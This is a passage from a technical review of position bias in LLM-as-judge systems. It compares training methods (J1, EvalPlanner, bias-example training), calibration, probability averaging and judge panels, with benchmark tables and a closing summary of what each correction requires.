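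A judge that always picks the first response is right half the time, so it would earn an average of 0.5 from a reward for each correct verdict. It would earn nothing from the consistency reward, which requires picking the correct winner in both orders. Random guessing would earn an average of 0.5 from the first reward and 0.25 from the second. Requiring the correct winner also stops the judge from earning rewards by consistently choosing the longer response when it is worse.

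| Judge | JudgeBench, both orders | FollowBenchEval, both orders | RewardBench, one order | Human preferences, one order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.3% | 30.2% | 69.5% | 56.4% |
| J1, 8B | 42.0% | 48.3% | 85.7% | 60.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 48.6% | 52.2% | 85.4% | 65.9% |
| J1, 70B | 60.0% | 69.3% | 93.3% | 66.3% |

In the columns marked "both orders", a pair counts as correct only if the judge is right both times. FollowBenchEval tests whether responses meet several constraints at once. The human preferences come from Chatbot Arena.

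Accuracy therefore rose along with performance in both orders, but the larger model's agreement with human preferences barely changed. From the known winners in the training data, it may have learned to find mistakes and missed instructions more than to predict what people like.

The scores for both orders don't show how much of the gain came from fewer flips, because a judge can also improve by being right more often on pairs where it was already consistent. Accuracy in each order on the same pairs, put into the flip-rate formula above, would separate the two effects.

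EvalPlanner is an earlier judge trained on the same pairs as J1 with a different method. Its 8B version scored 83.0% on RewardBench, close to J1, with each pair judged in one order. On JudgeBench, with each pair judged in both orders, it scored 30.2%, slightly below the untrained model. Training a judge to pick the better response therefore does not always make it right in both orders. J1 and EvalPlanner also differ in how training updates the model, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the consistency reward.

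Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a pointwise version on the same pairs, which earns a reward if the better response scores higher.

### Training against twelve biases at once

In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained judges to resist position bias and 11 other biases, including preferences for length, confident wording and attractive formatting. GPT-4o wrote worse responses that displayed a chosen feature, such as confident wording, but for position bias the team changed the order of the responses.

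Their main measure, the bias sensitivity rate, is the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong after the researchers introduce the bias. The position test puts the better response first, then moves it to second. Before this training, the rate for position was 52.8% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 45.8% for Qwen3-8B and 7.9% for DeepSeek-R1.

This test detects only a preference for the first slot. A judge that favours the second slot is more likely to pick the better response when it moves there, so the judge could score close to zero however strong its bias is. Starting half the pairs with the better response second would fix this.

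The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B as a generative judge. The first three columns average over all the biases, and position accounts for about 11% of the test items. On RewardBench and JudgeBench, a verdict counted as correct only if it was right in both orders.

| Training | Sensitivity rate | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, bias added | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
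| None | 26.9% | 71.8% | 61.4% | 68.3% | 37.1% |
| Without bias examples | 20.7% | 73.1% | 64.9% | 80.4% | 53.4% |
| With bias examples | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% | 79.7% | 49.7% |

Training with bias examples cut the sensitivity rate by more than half and improved accuracy on RewardBench and JudgeBench. But accuracy was slightly higher on RewardBench and 3.7 points higher on JudgeBench after the same training without those examples. A judge with less position bias should do better when it has to be right in both orders, so these results give no evidence that the bias examples themselves reduced position bias.

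The trained judge was also more accurate after the researchers added the bias, rising from 72.1% to 77.4%. It stayed correct on 89.2% of the pairs it had originally judged correctly, which accounts for 64.3 points of the later 77.4%. The other 13.1 points came from the 27.9% of pairs it had originally got wrong, so it judged nearly half of those correctly after the misleading feature was added.

Ignoring features such as confident wording would not explain this improvement. The judge may have learned to treat them as signs of a bad response, because the worse response had them in both the training and the test data. The researchers could check for this overcorrection by adding the same features to the better response.

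### Using the judge's probabilities

Calibration leaves the judge unchanged and adjusts the probabilities it gives to each verdict. *CalibraEval* (2024) uses this to reduce selection bias, a judge's preference for certain slots or labels. One of its measures, RStd, is the standard deviation of a judge's accuracy across the slots where the right answer can appear. The paper reports that calibration lowered RStd and raised accuracy on average. Some bias remained, with RStd still averaging 2.2 to 6.6 points in six sets of results.

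A simpler approach averages the probabilities from both orders and picks the candidate with the higher average, as *TrustJudge* does. Feng and colleagues tested this approach on 120 items with known answers and also tried two ways of combining their two judges. In cells with two figures, the first is for Qwen and the second for Gemma.

| | One call | Averaged probabilities | Both judges' probabilities | Both judges' votes |
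|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls per verdict | 1 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Accuracy | 67.5%, 78.8% | 82.6%, 82.3% | 83.4% | 83.5% or 86.3% |
| Verdicts that differ between orders | 42%, 17% | 0%, 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Verdicts that differ between two wordings | 32.5%, 6.7% | 2.6%, 4.3% | 3.4% | 11.0% |

The zeros in the third row follow from the design, because every combined verdict already includes both orders. The accuracy figures are more informative. Averaging raised Qwen's accuracy by 15 points, whereas turning disagreements into ties often lowers accuracy on items with a definite answer.

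Some of Qwen's gain comes from using the verdict probabilities rather than from removing position bias. At temperature 1, a single call sometimes returns a less likely verdict by chance, which using the probabilities avoids. A comparison with the most likely verdict in one order would show how much the second order adds. The table uses four calls per verdict, but two calls gave almost the same stability across wordings.

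This method requires access to the judge's probabilities and a reply that begins with the verdict. The reply began with the verdict in 99.7% of Qwen's calls and all of Gemma's.

Matching human preferences is a separate task from correcting order effects. Cai and colleagues therefore first estimate the order effects of several judges, then use a limited number of human comparisons to correct the remaining differences between the judges and people.

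### Panels of judges

Combining several judges reduces position bias only if their biases cancel out, and the three judges that Zhang and colleagues tested on news summaries all favoured the summary shown second. Based on their estimated biases, if the three vote independently and see the same order, the second of two equally good summaries wins the majority vote 89% of the time. The average judge would choose it 77% of the time, so voting makes the bias stronger. Showing different orders to different judges would not fully remove the bias, because the judges' biases differ so much in strength.

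Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) make the general argument in *CARE* that majority votes can amplify mistakes that judges share. Their method uses patterns in how the judges' scores rise and fall together to try to separate true quality from other shared influences, such as length and style. It normally treats the strongest shared pattern as quality. Across 12 benchmarks, it reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with other ways of combining judges.

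CARE is not a substitute for swapping, however. If the pairs appear in only one order and every judge gives the first slot the same bonus on every pair, the bonus doesn't affect how the scores rise and fall together, so a method based on those patterns can't detect it.

In Feng and colleagues' comparison, adding a second judge helped little once the first had used both orders. Averaging the two judges' probabilities gave 83.4%, about a point more than either judge alone, but took twice as many calls. Counting their votes with a method called PGED gave 83.5% when even splits counted as no answer and 86.3% when a coin toss decided them. The vote count also depended more on the wording of the prompt, mostly because of random variation between calls.

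### What each correction needs

The table compares these methods with corrections from earlier sections. All of them address the order of whole answers, except reordering the rubric and DeBias-CLIP's training. None corrects early-sentence bias.

| Correction | What it needs | Bias it addresses | Check against human or objective labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both orders, disagreements become ties | Two calls | Slot | Yes; results depend on how ties count |
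| Both orders, averaged probabilities | At least two calls and the judge's probabilities | Slot | Yes, known answers |
| Statement about which answer usually wins | One call, after measuring the judge's bias | Slot or label | The planned test covered slots and ties, not accuracy |
| Reasoning before the verdict | One longer call | Slot, with mixed results | Yes, human votes and known answers |
| "Equal" option with reflection, as in the tests by Zarei and colleagues | Extra calls to assess each answer | Slot | No |
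| PORTIA | Two to four calls | Slot | Yes, a study with five people |
| J1 | Training pairs and access to the weights | Slot | Yes, human preferences and known answers |
| Training with bias examples | Training pairs and access to the weights | Slot and 11 other biases | Yes, but the gains are not specific to position |
| CalibraEval | The judge's probabilities | Slot and label | Yes |
| Panel of judges | At least one call per judge, and both orders | Slot, only if the panel uses both orders | Yes, known answers |
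| PINE | The weights, control of attention, and about twice the time for pairs | Slot | Yes, known answers |
| Reordering the rubric | Three to ten calls | Rubric order | Yes, human ratings |
| DeBias-CLIP's training | Training captions and access to the weights | Weight of early sentences | Yes, matching captions to images |
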